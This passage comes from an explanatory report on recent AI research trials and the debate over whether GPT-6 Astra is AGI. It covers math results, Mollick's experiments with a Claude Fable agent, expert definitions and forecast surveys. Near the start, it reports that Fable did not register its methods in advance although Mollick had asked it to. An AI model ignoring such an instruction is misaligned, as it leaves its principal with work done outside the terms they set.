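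Mollick then gave Fable a field, entrepreneurship, and asked it to find an unsolved question and write a paper. Fable chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick considers the paper close to a real contribution, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and cut nothing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had also responded to criticism by adding material. Fable did not register its methods in advance, although Mollick had asked it to. He also wrote that no human had fully checked the results.

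One enthusiast chose which trials to run and which to write about. But he reports failures in detail, which makes the successes easier to believe.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the method | Attempts | Cost | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | Thomas Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | 68, with 2 successes | About $20,000 | A Lean program |
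| Cycle double cover | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | One announced run by 64 copies | Just under an hour | Bloom praised the proof |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | Agents, with staff pooling their ideas | Groups of agents on all six open prize problems | About 130 billion output tokens | Lean; the Clay institute's review continues |
| October manuscripts | OpenAI | An unreleased model, with unpublished prompts | About 4,000 problems, 372 groups of results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result | Lean for some |
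| Two AI research questions | Authors of unpublished papers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Two main runs, both rejected | Less than half of $3,000 each, plus computing for experiments | The same authors |
| Mollick's business | Mollick set the goal, Fable chose the service | Claude Fable 5.2 | One, stopped before launch | No launch costs | Mollick judged the plan |
| Mollick's research paper | Mollick set the field, Fable chose the question | Claude Fable 5.2 | One, with many revisions | Less than an hour of Mollick's time | AI reviewers; no human in full |

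The successes with the firmest evidence are in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and the clearest failures are in research that can't be checked this way. Automatic checking probably isn't the whole explanation for this difference. The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof before Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, so Lean can't have guided the whole search. Automatic checking also didn't help Astra with 66 of the 68 Erdős problems.

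A project called First Proof helps to separate the possible causes. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have answered but not published, and human referees grade the proofs. On seven of the ten questions in the second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade, with no automatic check. These questions had short proofs, so they were probably easier than Bloom's, but both sets came with an exact statement of what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question, and they failed at this. A precise question may therefore matter as much as an automatic check.

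Checking is still useful for separating good answers from bad. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that in First Proof's first round, the models solved about eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. Making that choice was part of solving the problem.

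None of these cases shows a system choosing a worthwhile problem entirely by itself. Erdős and Bloom, OpenAI's staff, Alpöge and the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers chose most of the problems. Mollick's trials come closest, since Fable picked both the newsletter and the question about registration fees. But Mollick had asked for a business and a paper, just as the owner of the shoe shop might say that sales have fallen without saying why. Fable's choices look sensible, but no customer has paid for the newsletter and no journal has accepted the paper.

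In mathematics, choosing a problem is less distinct from solving one. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it. Astra must have found some of these statements itself to solve Bloom's problems, because nobody gave them to it. It was therefore choosing smaller problems to work on, even though someone else had chosen the larger one.

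## What experts conclude, and why they disagree

Experts can accept every published result about GPT-6 Astra, from the ARC games to the Erdős problems, and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Some define the term differently. Others disagree about how much a test score proves or whether today's methods can go much further.

### The claims of September 2026

Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the September 3 briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he thought it did. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him guessing which model people will one day credit with AGI's arrival: "I think it might be about this model". Nvidia's Jensen Huang then said that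 "AGI has arrived".

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Yet in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of what intelligence is with a test.

OpenAI was more careful than its president. Its launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, and OpenAI's charter still defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office work with many steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed more than half of the test, so it doesn't obviously meet the charter's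 definition unless people would do even worse.

The newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* asks why OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. The reason may be innocent, since GPT-5.4 had already reached 83% in March, which left little room for improvement. The article also reports that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would once have ended when OpenAI reached AGI, but under the contract terms in effect since April 27, they run through 2030 regardless. Brockman could therefore use the term "AGI" without financial consequences for either company, which is a reason to give his use of it less weight.

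### Different meanings of the same word

The consultancy Forrester agrees that AGI is here. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra in the first of four stages, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works within a specific domain under close supervision and can carry out related tasks over several days. It can notice gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them.

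This definition allows a system to be confined to one domain and closely supervised, so it leaves out the generality and independence that make up most of what other people mean by AGI. Google DeepMind also uses the word "Competent", but for a system that matches the median skilled adult across most tasks, so Forrester and DeepMind could classify Astra differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

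Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks Brockman's date is several years too late. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he made the same case with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023. He treats generality and skill as separate scales. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any request.

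Two researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it want more than breadth. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from much less reading. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection resembles Chollet's definition, since both concern how much experience a system needs. Goertzel's is harder to assess without an agreed way to recognise a creative spark.

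The most detailed argument that current models qualify as AGI appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out their case. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say we can recognise clear examples, such as that people have general intelligence and calculators don't. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads.

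Chen and colleagues then argue that several supposed requirements for general intelligence are unnecessary. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a standard plays as well as one who took a year.

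The chess example shows where Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet, who would call the faster learner more intelligent. It also raises a difficulty for their own definition, because learning something new by Friday is itself a cognitive task that people can do, and someone who needs ten years to learn the same thing can't do it.

Their replies about bodies and goals have a similar problem. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that they define AGI by what people can do, but then say that counting tasks that require movement is biased towards humans. Another commenter, Will Conner, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle example doesn't rule this out. For example, an oracle could give excellent advice about a shoe shop's falling sales, but somebody would first have to notice that they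 were falling.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Showing that a model has some general intelligence is much easier than showing that it has reached the human level most definitions of AGI require.

### How much a test result proves

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, argues that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because the right output doesn't logically require it. A large enough table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could supply the replies in any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so it can't explain how any real assistant works.

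His second argument, that what we know about how a machine was built should affect what we infer from its answers, has more practical force. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. The contamination that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks illustrates the problem. The argument is weaker for private games with new rules, which had no official solution to memorise. Maudlin would still not accept that output alone proves intelligence, so no improvement in test scores could settle his disagreement with Chen and colleagues.

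In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their short reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that developers can train models for benchmarks and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they cite, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to remain confident.

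This difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on a model's advice. But the experiment detected it through behaviour, by looking at confidence and reasons as well as the final rating, so it is a better argument for more thorough tests than for distrusting behavioural tests in general. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, but its formula counts only the rewards an agent collects, so it doesn't support their argument about processes.

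Some of their other evidence is out of date. They discount AI solutions to Erdős problems partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, but Astra has since solved some that Thomas Bloom chose for their significance. They also say models recombine existing techniques, which may still be true of Astra's solutions.

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed since 1950. Several involve more than answering questions. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot student test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. In the employment test, it has to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

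AGI Society cites only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain. It says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. It also doesn't credit Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because a stronger internal model produced it. This is sensible, since having one model that proves theorems and another that operates a desktop computer doesn't show that either can do both.

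The society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, which stresses that not having taken a test is different from failing it. Astra couldn't take the coffee test without a robot body, for example, and that would be little evidence about its reasoning.

Passing one of the older tests might not show much either. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, people chatted with GPT-4.5 and another person at the same time, and they judged the model to be the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model to adopt a human-like persona. It did much worse without that instruction, so part of its success came from following the researchers' directions.

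Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test for it. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence.

### What the critics think is missing

Gary Marcus has offered one of the few public standards for AGI that people can check. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. AGI Society reports that Marcus referred to the list in his response to Huang.

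Two of the tasks are to understand a new film and a new novel as an ordinary person would. Others are to write short biographies without inventing facts, write legal briefs without inventing cases, learn almost any new video game within hours, and reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. Another is to translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to produce, with little or no human involvement, a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

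A system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score seven and fail. To pass, it would have to do something that almost no person has done, so the list is more useful for confirming that a system is extraordinary than for identifying one with ordinary human abilities.

Astra has come closest on the games and the proofs, but neither result is conclusive. The ARC games are small grids without the physics or stories of commercial video games. Astra has translated difficult proofs into Lean, but the task covers any proof in the literature. The Navier–Stokes result might count as a prize-level discovery, but OpenAI's staff directed the agents, so it is hard to say there was little human involvement. The published results therefore don't show that any system can do eight of the ten tasks.

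Marcus's most frequent criticism is that AI systems lack an explicit model of the world, written in symbols they can inspect and manipulate. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem quotes his first reaction to Astra. Marcus called it impressive and said it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds such models during some of its best work. He may be right that they were needed. But if Astra learned to build them through training, their absence was not a permanent limit of systems based on language models.

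Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks language models lack a world model, but in a broader sense. He wants a system to learn how physical things behave, largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions before it acts. Chen and colleagues set a lower standard, requiring only that a model can answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances. A language model that can say a dropped glass will break on tiles but probably not on a pillow would meet that standard, but it could still fall short of LeCun's if it couldn't predict how the glass would slip from a wet hand. Success in the ARC games shows that models can learn the rules of a small artificial world, but it is only weak evidence that they can learn how objects behave in a real kitchen.

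Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute focuses on abstraction, the ability to find the idea that several examples share. In 2025, she and her colleagues asked reasoning models to solve simple grid puzzles and state the rules they used. The best model was about as accurate as people when it received the grids as text, but its stated rules relied on surface features that happened to fit more often than people's did. A solver that relies on such features may fail when the next puzzle changes them. Astra's success in games whose later levels combine earlier rules suggests that newer models rely less on surface features, although ARC Prize scores only their moves and doesn't assess their explanations.

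Demis Hassabis says current systems fall short on continual learning, memory and consistency. Tom's Guide describes the inconsistency as models solving difficult mathematics but still making basic logical mistakes. Hassabis's objection is the most compatible with rapid progress, because meeting it would require improving current systems rather than replacing them.

### What will happen next

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have quickly become shorter. In December 2025, he said it was five to ten years away. By May 2026, he was suggesting about 2030, and he has since said 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change reflects new evidence.

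If he is right about what is missing, better memory and fewer careless mistakes would close much of the gap. LeCun's view implies that even an assistant with perfect memory would handle the physical world badly, so developers would need a different kind of system. Todd, writing before Astra, avoided the word AGI in his forecast and gave about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029. This is easier to check than a forecast of AGI because it specifies what AI would have to do.

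Surveys collect the views of many more people, but their questions differ. The forecasts in the table are medians or, for AI Impacts, combined estimates.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Researchers with papers in leading AI venues (2,778 in the whole survey) | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
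| AI Impacts, October 2023 | A different random group from the same survey | When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published March 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
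| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A panel of experts, and forecasters with strong records | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that happen? | 2050 for experts, 2047 for the forecasters |

The answers to the two AI Impacts questions were 69 years apart, although they should be nearly the same, since a machine that did every task better and more cheaply would leave no occupation for people. The word "occupation" may have made respondents think of whole jobs, with their customers and colleagues, instead of separate tasks. A gap that large is a reason not to treat any of these dates as precise.

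The AAAI question doesn't define "current approaches". Since early 2025, models have improved partly through much more reinforcement learning and through better harnesses. Respondents might disagree about whether that is scaling or a new method, so later progress doesn't clearly show whether the 76% were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could expect a system to meet Hassabis's standard in 2029 but not expect one to meet this definition until much later. The condition in the question also makes the forecast date look earlier than it would without that condition. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is about 40%.

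None of these surveys asked people to examine a particular system. The AAAI respondents answered before GPT-5 or ARC-AGI-3 existed, and the 2026 panel answered before Astra's release. Their answers show what researchers and forecasters expected at the time, which is useful for planning. Someone would have to test Astra directly to find out whether it can make sense of a new film or write a legal brief without inventing cases.
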